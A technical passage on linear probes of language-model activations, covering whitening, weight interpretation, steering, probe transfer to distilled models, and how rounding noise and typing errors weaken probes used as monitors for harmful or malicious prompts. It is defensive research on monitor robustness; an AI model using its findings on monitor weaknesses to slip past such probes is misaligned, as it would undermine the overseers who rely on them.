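Whitening divides the activations along each principal axis by the square root of the estimated eigenvalue, so it magnifies them too much along axes whose variance the sample underestimates. In the earlier example of 5,000 uncorrelated activations in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest sample eigenvalue is about 0.009 instead of 1. After whitening, the training activations have variance 1 along that axis, but new activations have a variance of about 110.

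The synthetic model has the same problem. Holstege and colleagues' proof shows that, with balanced classes and more noise coordinates than examples, the max-margin probe on data whitened with the sample covariance is the minimum-norm fit to the labels. It therefore has the same error peak near n = d. Their formula for the weights implies that the noise coordinates add a variance of about

0.01/(q/n − 1)

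to the score of a new example. With twice as many noise coordinates as examples, the standard deviation is 0.1, which is small compared with the core feature's ±0.97. With only 1% more, it is 1.0, and the probe misclassifies about one new example in six. Their simulations confirmed that accuracy was poor at q = n and recovered on both sides.

The usual remedy is to correct the eigenvalues before dividing by them. Shrinkage estimators keep the sample eigenvectors and change only the eigenvalues, as *Eigenvector overlaps in large sample covariance matrices and nonlinear shrinkage estimators* (2024) explains. Linear shrinkage moves all the eigenvalues towards their average by the same proportion, which has the same effect on the direction of an LDA probe as choosing a penalty α. Nonlinear shrinkage corrects each eigenvalue separately, and linear shrinkage rarely does better, according to *Nonlinear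 shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012).

If the eigenvectors are kept fixed, the best replacement for each eigenvalue, in squared error, is the true variance along that eigenvector, uⱼᵀΣuⱼ. In the example with 5,000 activations, this variance is 1 for every axis, so whitening would no longer magnify any of them. The true covariance is unknown, but the held-out variances from the earlier split-half check approximate these values. Unlabelled activations work as well as labelled ones here, provided they come from similar inputs, and are usually much easier to collect.

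Holstege and colleagues used nonlinear shrinkage for their main results. It gave higher average accuracy than the plain sample covariance on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the differences weren't statistically significant. On MultiNLI, which has over 200,000 training examples, the two were almost equivalent.

Shrinkage corrects errors in the estimated variances, but it doesn't protect against isotropic noise when the probe is used. Even with an accurate estimate, whitening magnifies an axis with a variance of 0.01 tenfold, along with any noise on it. Whitening with Σ + σ²I instead limits the magnification to 1/σ. A difference-of-means probe in those coordinates is equivalent to the probe with the matched penalty, so it can return to a high-variance shortcut, as in the table above. After this adjustment, it's worth checking accuracy on noisy examples where the shortcut is wrong.

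## Interpreting and comparing probe weights

Ridge penalties, whitening and small samples can change a probe's weights a great deal while barely changing its scores on clean data. The weights therefore may not show where a model stores a property, and the angle between two probes' weight vectors may not show whether they detect the same thing.

### Large weights without a signal

Suppose one coordinate of an activation contains a signal s plus a disturbance d, and a second coordinate contains only the disturbance:

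x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The readout w = (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. Its two weights are equal in magnitude, although x₂ carries no signal and its weight only cancels the disturbance in x₁.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn researchers who decode brain recordings. In such recordings, x₁ and x₂ could be two sensors that both pick up the heartbeat. A surgeon who uses the weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

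A coordinate without any signal can have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes don't differ in x₂. Within each class, x₁ and x₂ have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The LDA weights are then proportional to (1, 2). Using x₂ to cancel part of the variation in x₁ raises the separation d′ from 2.97 to 4.63. But the large weight on x₂ also adds input noise to the probe's output. If isotropic noise has a variance above 0.15, a probe that ignores x₂ separates the classes better than the LDA probe.

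A feature with zero weight can also contain the signal. For example, if x₁ contains the signal and x₂ is a copy of x₁ with extra independent noise, the best readout gives x₂ a weight of zero.

### From weights to patterns

A forward model describes how hidden quantities produce the data, and a backward model estimates those quantities from the data. The sum x = Fa + η is a forward model, while a probe is a backward model. Haufe and colleagues convert a readout into the corresponding part of a forward model, which they call its activation pattern. For a single readout, the pattern is proportional to

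Σw

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the first example, if s has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with d, the pattern is (1, 0), however strong the disturbance is. The LDA example also has a pattern along (1, 0). In the noisy-copy example, the two entries are equal, which correctly shows that both coordinates contain the signal.

With several readouts, the correction must also account for correlations between their scores. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the general formula as ΣVΣ_s⁻¹, where the columns of V are the weight vectors and Σ_s is the covariance of their scores. The paper uses the method to locate the brain areas that contribute to its decoder.

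The pattern doesn't always match the feature direction. To see when it does, write the activation as x = af + n, where n is everything except the target feature and has covariance N. If the feature strength a has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with n, then

Σw = (f·w)f + Nw

The first term points along f, so the pattern points along f only if Nw is zero or also points along f. Nw points along f when w = N⁻¹f, which is the least noisy readout when all the other features count as noise. The pattern therefore recovers the feature direction if the target is uncorrelated with everything else in the activation and w is the least noisy readout for that data.

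Correlated features violate the first condition. Suppose "is harmful" and "sounds harmful" have directions f₁ and f₂, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. Without noise, the readout that isolates "is harmful" has the pattern f₁ + 0.9f₂. Changing "sounds harmful" alone doesn't change this readout, but the pattern contains almost as much of that feature as of the target.

Sadeghi and Becker show that the pattern for an LDA probe is proportional to δ, the difference between the class means, so computing it doesn't require estimating a covariance. But δ is the feature direction only if the target feature is the only thing that differs, on average, between the classes. If the training data contains a shortcut, the pattern will include that too.

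For other probes, multiplying the weights by Σ can give the wrong pattern. In the earlier example, with δ = (1, 0.3) and within-class variances of 1 and 0.01, the difference-of-means probe already has weights along δ, but multiplying them by Σ gives a pattern along (1, 0.07), which understates the second coordinate. Multiplying a penalised probe's weights by Σ also understates the low-variance axes. If the penalty matches the expected isotropic noise, using the covariance of the noisy activations instead of Σ restores δ.

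The covariance used to compute a probe's pattern from its weights should come from held-out activations. On the training data, an unpenalised least-squares probe always has a pattern proportional to the sample difference of means, even if its weights are mostly sampling error. This is because least squares gives the fitted scores the same covariance with each coordinate as the labels have. A plausible pattern on the training data is therefore no evidence that the weights are good.

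### Reading a property and changing it

Researchers often reuse a probe's weights as a steering vector, which they add to activations to change a model's behaviour. In the first example, adding the weights (1, −1) raises the signal by 2 but also lowers the disturbance by 1. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises the signal by 1 and leaves the disturbance unchanged, so the pattern is the better choice for changing only the signal.

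Sadeghi and Becker tested this by steering their three language models with each direction in the family from LDA to the difference of means. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering increased the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive words against negative ones.

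In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. Steering worked best with penalties of 10 to 316 times the average within-class variance, compared with about one to three times for probing. The same order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

The size of the difference depended on the concept. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. That gain is less reliable, because Sadeghi and Becker used different text for probing and steering in the main experiment, and when they matched the texts, the gain disappeared in two of the three models. The best steering direction was still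 closer to the difference of means in every case.

One simple explanation is that only the part of the push along δ changes behaviour. Predictions based on this assumption correlated with the measured effects along the family at 0.91 to 1.00. The predicted sizes were less accurate for the Gemma model, where a direction near the best truthfulness probe had 64% of the effect of the difference of means, compared with a prediction of 33%. Directions perpendicular to δ can therefore affect behaviour too.

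In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) also found that a direction that works well for probing may not work well for steering. They extracted some directions that separated true from false statements across many domains and others that did so within only one. Steering along the domain-specific directions increased a model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along a general direction slightly reduced it.

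Weights and directions also transform differently when the coordinates change. If a coordinate's values become ten times as large, the feature direction's entry for it grows tenfold, but the probe's weight on it must shrink to a tenth to keep the same score. Similarly, if a matrix M maps activations of model A to those of model B, a steering direction δ becomes Mδ, but using a probe w fitted to model A on model B requires a matrix R that maps model B's activations x back to model A's. The probe's score is then w·(Rx) = (Rᵀw)·x, so its weights in model B are Rᵀw.

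Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while the transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect. The steering share was lower in 11 of 12 cases, but this comparison favours probes because AUROC changes little near its maximum. Measured by d′, the probes kept 65% to 79%, more than the steering share in 9 of 12 cases. The 12 cases aren't independent because they all come from the same three models.

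### Different weights, similar scores

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering vectors from seven types of training prompt pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall. Probes whose weights point in different directions can also perform similarly, often because the weights differ along directions in which activations hardly vary.

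Suppose the activations have variances of 1 and 0.01 along two uncorrelated coordinates, and compare the probes

u = (1, 2), v = (1, −2)

The two probes' weight vectors have a cosine of −0.6, an angle of 127°. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.92, because the second coordinate contributes only 0.04 of each score's variance of 1.04.

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes the variance into account:

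uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here the numerator is 1 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) × 0.01 = 0.96, and both factors under the square root are 1.04, so the result is 0.92. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two scores on data with covariance Σ, because uᵀΣv is their covariance. It equals the ordinary cosine if the activations have the same variance in every direction.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that activations with 8,192 coordinates have an effective dimensionality below 100. Two probes can therefore differ along thousands of directions with little effect on their scores, and training on small samples produces many such differences.

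Isotropic noise reveals these differences because it adds σ² to the variance in every direction. The table shows its effect on probes u and v when both are applied to the same noisy activations. The last column assumes normally distributed scores and a threshold at the mean.

| Noise variance | Correlation of scores | Verdicts that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 17% |
| 0.04 | 0.68 | 26% |
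| 0.25 | 0.09 | 47% |
| 1 | −0.34 | 61% |
| Very large | −0.60 | 70% |

As isotropic noise grows, the correlation between two probes' outputs approaches the ordinary cosine of their weights, which is the correlation between their responses to the noise alone. The ordinary cosine is therefore still useful for judging whether two probes will make the same errors under such noise. For noise with another covariance Σ_η, replacing Σ with Σ + Σ_η gives the correlation.

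In this example, averaging the two probes gives (1, 0), because the weights on the weak coordinate cancel. On clean data, the averaged probe's output has a correlation of 0.98 with that of each original probe, but isotropic noise adds only a fifth as much variance to it.

### Predicting AUROC on other data

If two probes give similar scores on a dataset, they should also classify it about equally well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests this on several kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, facts about fictional worlds, and lies that agree with a user's stated belief. For each pair of datasets, it computes the Mahalanobis cosine between a probe fitted to the first and a reference probe fitted to the second, using the second dataset's covariance. A linear fit on this cosine predicted the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with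 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the test to three models and 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on classifying gender, and eight on general language tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. The table gives R² for each measure.

| Model and datasets | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
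|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The results at three other layers of the largest model were similar, with R² between 0.96 and 0.99 for the Mahalanobis cosine.

To explain the straight line, Ying and colleagues assume balanced classes, normally distributed scores within each class, and an LDA probe v as the reference. Since Σv is proportional to δ, the Mahalanobis cosine between any probe u and v depends only on how well each separates the classes. Their formula simplifies to

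Mahalanobis cosine = r(u)/r(v), where r = d′/√(d′² + 4)

and r is the correlation between a probe's score and the class label. If the reference separates the classes almost perfectly, r(v) is close to 1, and the Mahalanobis cosine is just r(u). AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), which flattens out at large d′ in much the same way:

| Separation d′ | r | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.56r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
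| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The slope of 0.56 is 1/√π. The straight line must fail near r = 1, where it would predict an AUROC above 1.

### Where the prediction fails

Ying and colleagues also violated the theory's conditions one at a time. In the tests on real activations, they used the truthfulness datasets for the first two violations below and the general language tasks for the third.

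| Change | Data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Σ_W in place of Σ | Real | 0.83 |
| Difference-of-means probe as the reference | Real | 0.79 |
| Σ with all correlations between coordinates removed | Real | 0.002 |
| Best possible d′ between 0.1 and 2 | Synthetic | 0.67 |
| Share of positive examples between 50% and 0.4% | Synthetic | 0.84 |

Normality matters less. In simulations with scores that were clearly not normal, the relation remained close to a straight line.

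The Mahalanobis cosine depends on class balance, which matters for monitors because harmful requests are rare. Suppose the best probe has a d′ of 4 and the probe under test has a d′ of 2, and therefore an AUROC of 0.92. The cosine between them is 0.79 with balanced classes but 0.51 if only 0.4% of the examples are positive, although the AUROC is the same. A cosine calculated from ordinary traffic therefore can't be compared with one from a balanced test set.

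The high R² on real data is also less surprising than it looks. Ying and colleagues split each new dataset in half, fitted the reference and estimated the covariance on one half, and measured AUROC on the other. The best separation (d′) on the first half ranged from 22 to 2,725 across all conditions. These values can't describe performance on new examples, since even a d′ of 22 would mean practically no errors. They probably come from overfitting, because each half contained at most about 2,000 examples and the largest model's activations had thousands more dimensions than that.

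With so few examples, an almost unpenalised LDA reference probe has training scores that are effectively the labels, so the Mahalanobis cosine becomes the correlation between the labels and the scores of the probe under test. The experiment therefore comes close to predicting a probe's performance on one half of a dataset from its performance on the other half. Using logistic regression for the reference probe gave very similar results. Fitting the reference probe and estimating the covariance on separate samples would be a stronger test of whether the weights themselves predict transfer.

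The method also doesn't reduce the need for labels, because fitting the reference requires labelled examples from the new data, and those examples can be used to measure AUROC directly. The Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for comparing two already fitted probes when only unlabelled activations are available.

### Reusing a probe on a distilled model

Developers often replace a model with a successor trained from the same base. One common method is distillation, which trains the base model on text written by a stronger model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests whether a probe for harmful requests still works on the successor. It fits probes to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applies them unchanged to a distilled successor and an instruction-tuned successor of each.

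The training data were the 450 prompts of XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words such as "kill", as in killing a computer process and killing a person. The study measured rotation by comparing the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts in each base model with that in its successor.

| Successor | Rotation | Change in AUROC, XSTest | Change in AUROC, OR-Bench |
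|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 30.5° to 35.1° | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.015 to +0.042 |
| Instruction-tuned | 17.1° to 33.6° | −0.006 to +0.027 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

OR-Bench is a separate set of prompts not used in training. The size of the rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUROC. Directions built from unrelated labels, such as prompt length, rotated by comparable amounts under distillation, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

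If the classes had the same spread in every direction, a difference-of-means probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation after a rotation by θ. For the distilled models, this predicts 82% to 86%, but the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly fitted probe achieved. Rotation along directions that the probe gives no weight doesn't affect its scores. Replacing Σ with the within-class covariance Σ_W in the Mahalanobis cosine accounts for differences in spread between directions. If the reference is the successor's LDA probe, this cosine equals the share of the best separation that the transferred probe keeps.

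In one model family, the cosine between the two models' directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across training splits when the coordinates were not rescaled, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. The angles in the table use activations divided by the base model's standard deviations.

The similar AUROC results don't rule out a loss. The XSTest intervals include a drop of up to 0.045 in one distilled model, and these intervals are too narrow because the training splits overlap. All four distilled models were also trained with the same recipe.

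A threshold can stop working even when AUROC stays similar. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. Thresholds transferred even less well between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because the probes gave those prompts lower scores. A transferred probe therefore needs a new threshold, set on labelled examples from the successor model and from the kind of traffic it will monitor.

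## Testing a probe under real disturbances

A probe with a carefully chosen threshold can still fail if activations during deployment differ from those in its training data. The causes range from tiny rounding errors to typos and prompts a hundred times longer than any in training. Researchers can measure the effect of one of these disturbances by running the model on the same labelled inputs with and without it and comparing the probe's scores.

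### Collecting pairs of activations

For each input i, record the clean activation xᵢ and the disturbed activation xᵢ′ at the layer and position the probe reads. The noise in that example is

ηᵢ = xᵢ′ − xᵢ

A typo can change the number of tokens, so positions in the original and altered text should match by role (for example, the last token of the user's message) rather than by index.

The two runs should differ only in the disturbance. In Khatri's experiments, the 32-bit versions of two models didn't fit on the main GPU and ran on another, so some comparisons changed both the number format and the hardware. Running the clean condition twice also helps to measure how much the results vary without the disturbance.

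The average of the ηᵢ is the mean shift μ, and their covariance around that average estimates Σ_η. Both are worth calculating separately for each class, because a new threshold cancels the mean shift only if it is the same for both. If the positive class shifts by μ₊ and the negative class by μ₋, the distance between the mean scores changes by

w·(μ₊ − μ₋)

and no threshold can undo that.

A few hundred pairs are enough to measure both a single probe's score noise and its mean score change. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the mean change is 7% of the score noise. Estimating all of Σ_η takes several times as many pairs as there are dimensions.

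### Comparing predicted and observed score changes

The noise formula gives the variance of the score changes as wᵀΣ_ηw. If Σ_η comes from the same pairs, this equals the observed variance exactly, whatever the data, so the agreement is no evidence that the model of the noise is right. Four other comparisons are informative:

- **One half of the inputs against the other.** Estimate the mean and variance of the score changes on one half and check them on the other. A large difference means that a few unusual inputs dominate.
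- **Observed variance against σ²‖w‖²**, where σ² is the average noise variance per coordinate. If the observed variance is much larger, the noise is concentrated along directions where the probe has large weights.
- **Observed flips against Φ(−m/s)**, averaged over the examples' margins m, with s the standard deviation of the score changes. This formula needs the mean shift removed first. An excess of flips suggests that the noise has heavy tails or is larger near the threshold.
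- **Score changes against clean scores.** The formulas assume that the two are unrelated. If high scores tend to fall and low scores tend to rise, the disturbance is also weakening the signal.

These comparisons should use the raw score w·x rather than the probability that a probe often outputs. Converting scores to probabilities compresses changes at both ends of the scale, so even mean-zero noise in the raw score pulls confident probabilities towards the middle on average.

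### Which results to report

Suppose a probe's mean scores for the two classes are 1 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The threshold allows 1% false positives. A disturbance raises negative scores by 0.05 on average, lowers positive scores by 0.05, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If all the distributions are normal, the results are:

| Measure | Clean | Disturbed, old threshold | Disturbed, new threshold |
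|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| True-positive rate | 37% | 36% | 22% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 2.8% | 1% |

With the old threshold, the probe seems to catch almost as many positives as before, but it produces nearly three times as many false positives. When the threshold is adjusted to restore a 1% false-positive rate, the probe catches fewer positives than before. A report should therefore give both the error rates at the old threshold and the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

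The flip rate is also worth reporting. At the old threshold, about 16% of the positives change classification. Roughly 9% go from caught to missed and 7% from missed to caught, so the true-positive rate changes by only about one point.

Estimating the rates of rare events requires large samples. If 1,000 negative examples set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, only ten lie above it, and the true rate could easily be 0.4% or 1.6%. If no flips occur in n independent examples, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

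### Rounding noise on identical text

Khatri tested the effect of rounding on 768 probes for three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes were logistic regressions and small neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one configuration and tested it on activations from others. The configurations used batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats.

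Batch size affects the activations because computers round after each addition. The order of the additions therefore affects the total, and in GPU software that order depends partly on the batch size. The table shows the effect of changing only the batch size, measured at the last token of the prompt. The shift is the length of η divided by the length of the activation.

| Number format | Typical shift | Verdicts that changed |
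|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.5% to 1.3% | 0.14% |
| float16 | 0.13% to 0.17% | 0.018% |
| float32 | At most 0.00005% | None |

Both bfloat16 and float16 use 16 bits, but float16 uses three more of them for precision, which makes its steps eight times finer. In the two models tested in both formats, the shift was about eight times smaller in float16. The flip rate was also about eight times lower, as expected for small noise. The close match is partly luck, since only about six of the float16 verdicts flipped (0.018%).

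The overall flip rate of 0.076% given earlier also includes pairs of runs in different formats. Accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons at the prompt. Activations at batch sizes 4 and 16 differed by no more than those at 4 and 8, so the shift doesn't grow with batch size.

Probes were much less sensitive than the models. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered 2.1% of the models' next-token choices, 15 times the share of probe verdicts it altered. A model chooses among about 100,000 tokens, and the two most likely are often nearly tied.

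These rates may understate how often noise would flip a safety monitor's verdicts. Both tasks were easy, so few examples lay near the threshold, and Khatri expects probes for harder tasks at low false-positive rates to be more sensitive. The threshold also changes how much each class is affected. In the earlier example with class means 2 standard deviations apart, score noise of 0.01 flips 0.19% of each class when the threshold is midway. At a threshold with 1% false positives, it flips 0.30% of positives and 0.02% of negatives. All the verdicts come from 1,870 test texts, so the evidence is narrower than it would be if each evaluation used new texts.

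### What the noise formula predicts for rounding

The variance of the noise has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the variance of the data, which may be because rounding errors are larger for larger numbers. If the noise and data covariances were exactly proportional, noise would make up the same share of the score's variance for every linear probe.

If most of the activations' squared length comes from variation around their mean, a shift of 1% of the activation's length adds noise with about 0.0001 of the activations' variance. The noise in the score is then 1% of the score's standard deviation. For normally distributed scores and equally common classes, this flips 0.23% of verdicts if the probe is 90% accurate and 0.05% if it is 99% accurate, which is close to the accuracies of the sentiment and spam probes. Averaging these two rates, weighted by the number of test texts, gives a rough prediction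 of 0.15%, compared with the 0.14% observed in bfloat16.

This agreement isn't a strong test. If only a quarter of the squared length were variation around the mean, the prediction would double. Isotropic noise of the same total size could also give a similar rate, depending on the probe. Its variance in the score, relative to that of proportional noise, is

(average eigenvalue of Σ) / (wᵀΣw / ‖w‖²)

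The predicted difference between isotropic and proportional noise depends on the ratio of the average eigenvalue of the activation covariance to the variance of the activations along the probe's weight vector. If that variance were a tenth of the average eigenvalue, isotropic noise would flip about three times as many classifications as proportional noise. If the two were equal, the predicted number of flips would be the same for both kinds of noise. Calculating the ratio requires only the weights and the activations, and anyone running such a test should report it.

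The rank correlation also doesn't show how large the noise is on the low-variance axes, partly because Khatri calculated it over only the 50 principal components with the most variance, out of thousands. A rank correlation compares only the order of the axes, not how quickly the noise declines. If the noise variance fell only as the square root of the data variance, the rank correlation would still be perfect. But on an axis with a ten-thousandth of the largest data variance, the ratio of noise variance to data variance would be 100 times what it is on the largest axis.

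### When rounding changes the text

Rounding has a much larger effect once the model starts generating text. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. Changing the batch size made 25% of the pairs of runs diverge by the twentieth token in bfloat16, but none in float32.

The next table pools all pairs of configurations. Texts count as matching if their tokens agreed at all four positions that Khatri recorded.

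| Position the probe reads | Flips, matching text | Flips, diverged text | Flips, all | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.04 points |
| Token 5 | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.87% | 0.18 points |
| Token 10 | 0.13% | 7.48% | 1.64% | 0.23 points |
| Token 20 | 0.15% | 12.87% | 2.76% | 0.31 points |

At token 20, the diverged texts made up 21% of the evaluations but about 96% of the flips. In these cases, η is the difference between the activations of two different texts. In an early layer, η was about as long as the activation, rather than 1% as long, so the formula for small noise does not apply.

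Once the texts diverged, the size of the original rounding error hardly affected how many verdicts changed. Between 12.5% and 15.8% of verdicts on diverged texts changed, whichever formats and batch sizes were compared. A coarser format only makes divergence more common. The probes were about as accurate on diverged texts as on matching ones, so the changed verdicts didn't come from text that was harder to classify.

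Changing the probe can't remove this source of disagreement. Khatri suggests either using software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size or running the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions before applying the probe. When testing a probe on generated text, it is worth measuring disagreement both with the same tokens forced in both runs, which isolates the rounding noise, and with the runs free to diverge, which shows how much the probe's verdicts vary in use.

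### Typing errors near the readout

Typing errors disturb an activation far more than rounding does. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced single letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard in 100 prompts and compared the activations in three language models. At the altered token, the activation kept its length but rotated by 43° to 56° on average. A rotation by θ moves an activation of length R by

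2R sin(θ/2)

which is 0.73R to 0.94R here, roughly 80 times the shift from rounding in bfloat16. For comparison, the activations of different prompts at the last token of the user's message were typically 35° apart.

The effect fades quickly over later tokens, falling below 15% of its original size after about ten tokens in the deepest layer measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, a wrong letter ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the activation at the end by only 4.7°. Replacing a final question mark rotated that activation by 7.9° when the replacement was a full stop and by 26.4° when it was a slash.

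These angles don't determine how much a probe's score changes, because a rotation perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. David and colleagues therefore also tested a linear probe that distinguishes malicious prompts from benign ones, using Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activations at the last token of the user's message. They trained it on about 135,000 prompts, more than 30 per dimension, so the peak in error near n = d probably doesn't explain any weakness.

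The test messages had 3.3 character edits on average. These included a wrong letter in the last word, another wrong letter earlier, a misplaced capital, and missing or changed punctuation at the end. In a separate check of three models at two levels of typing error, a language model judged that the models understood the request in the same way in 94.6% of cases.

| Measure | Clean | With typing errors |
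|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |

The probe makes substantially more errors, even though AUROC falls only slightly and stays close to 1. The share of pairs in which a benign prompt scores above a malicious one rises from 0.20% to 0.75%, nearly fourfold. The share of malicious prompts missed at a 1% false positive rate rises from 2.6% to 14.6%, more than fivefold.

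If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal variance, these AUROCs would correspond to true-positive rates of 96% and 87%, a loss of 9 points. The observed loss is 12 points, so most of the difference between the drop in AUROC and the drop in true-positive rate is expected from a good probe at a strict threshold. The rest may be because some prompts' scores changed much more than others. Scores stayed the same or rose for half the malicious prompts, but fell by at least 0.49 for one in twenty, on what appears to be a 0-to-1 probability scale.

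The mean score fell by 0.053 for malicious prompts and rose by 0.021 for benign ones. If these were raw scores, the changes would mean that the typing errors moved the class means closer together. But the scores are probabilities, and mean-zero noise in the raw scores could also produce these changes, so the averages can't show whether the typing errors weakened the signal or only added noise to it.

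### Three remedies for typing errors

A probe can read a single position, average over several, or select the positions that matter most. David and colleagues compared these designs on the edited messages and on a harsher test with a wrong letter in every second word. On the edited messages, they also tested two ways of protecting the original single-position probe. The table gives the change in the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, in percentage points.

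| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | An error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, last token, trained on mistyped text | −3.7 | – |
| Linear, last token of a fixed suffix | −0.6 | – |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small network, average over the message | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Small network, attention-weighted average | −0.5 | −3.8 |
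| Small network, maximum over the message | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Pooling works well when there are only a few errors because each error affects only a few positions, and averaging 16 activations divides the disturbance at any one of them by 16. A small neural network that used only the last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so the benefit came from using more positions rather than a more powerful classifier.

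When every second word contains an error, few positions are clean, and averaging removes only the part of the disturbance that varies between positions. An attention-weighted average can give damaged tokens less weight, and a maximum can ignore them. The probe that averaged over the whole message did worst, but it also used a different classifier from the probe that averaged 16 tokens, so it is unclear whether the range or the classifier was responsible. The harsher test also changed the models' behaviour. Only 50% to 76% of their answers were equivalent to the originals, compared with 82% to 96% for the lighter edits.

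**Training on mistyped text** recovered about 70% of the single-position probe's loss. The training messages had random combinations of typing errors, so the test didn't just repeat them. This is a practical way to fit a probe to noisy copies, using noise with the covariance that typing errors actually produce. In the two-dimensional example, making the probe robust with a ridge penalty greatly lowered its accuracy on clean inputs, but here the clean true-positive rate stayed at 97.5%. This suggests that the weights most exposed to typing errors contributed little to separating clean prompts.

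**A fixed suffix** of about 30 tokens of neutral text follows the user's message, and a newly trained probe reads the last token, where the effect of the errors has mostly faded. The system stores the model's intermediate results for the message, processes the suffix, and then discards the suffix so that the model's reply starts from the original message. The true-positive rate on clean messages also rose from 97.4% to 99.3%.

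The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds when the system processed one prompt at a time and 71 to 135 milliseconds for batches of 32. Putting the suffix in a separate system message left about half as much rotation as adding it to the user's message.

The suffix may work less well with many errors, because their remaining effects add up. When a prompt had two wrong letters, the rotation after the second was 1.8 to 2 times the rotation from a single wrong letter. If every second word had an error, many small effects could remain at the end of the suffix.

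### Telling noise from a change in the data

All of these tests compare an input with a disturbed version of itself. A probe can also fail because the inputs are a different kind from its training data, such as medical questions instead of general knowledge. These inputs have no clean versions to subtract, and the difference between the class means can point in a new direction.

Suppose the class means differ by δ = (2, 0) in the training data and by (0, 2) in the new data, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The readout w = (1, 0) separates the training classes with d′ = 2 but can't separate the new ones at all. The new data still contain the class information, since w = (0, 1) would separate the new classes with d′ = 2. Adding isotropic noise during training wouldn't help, because it adds no weight on the second coordinate.

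*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of failure in probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The team trained over 2,000 probes on question answering and summarisation, each with 1,800 examples, and tested them on increasingly different data. They scored how well each probe's reliability estimates ranked the answers. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one worse than random scores below 0. The table shows results for a small neural network probe that reads a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

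| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested linear probes within each dataset, the probes could still predict correctness well. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, but the relation between the two had changed between datasets. On a set of medical questions, a simple linear model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 with correctness when the model was trained on data from the same set, and −0.09 when it was trained on summarisation data.

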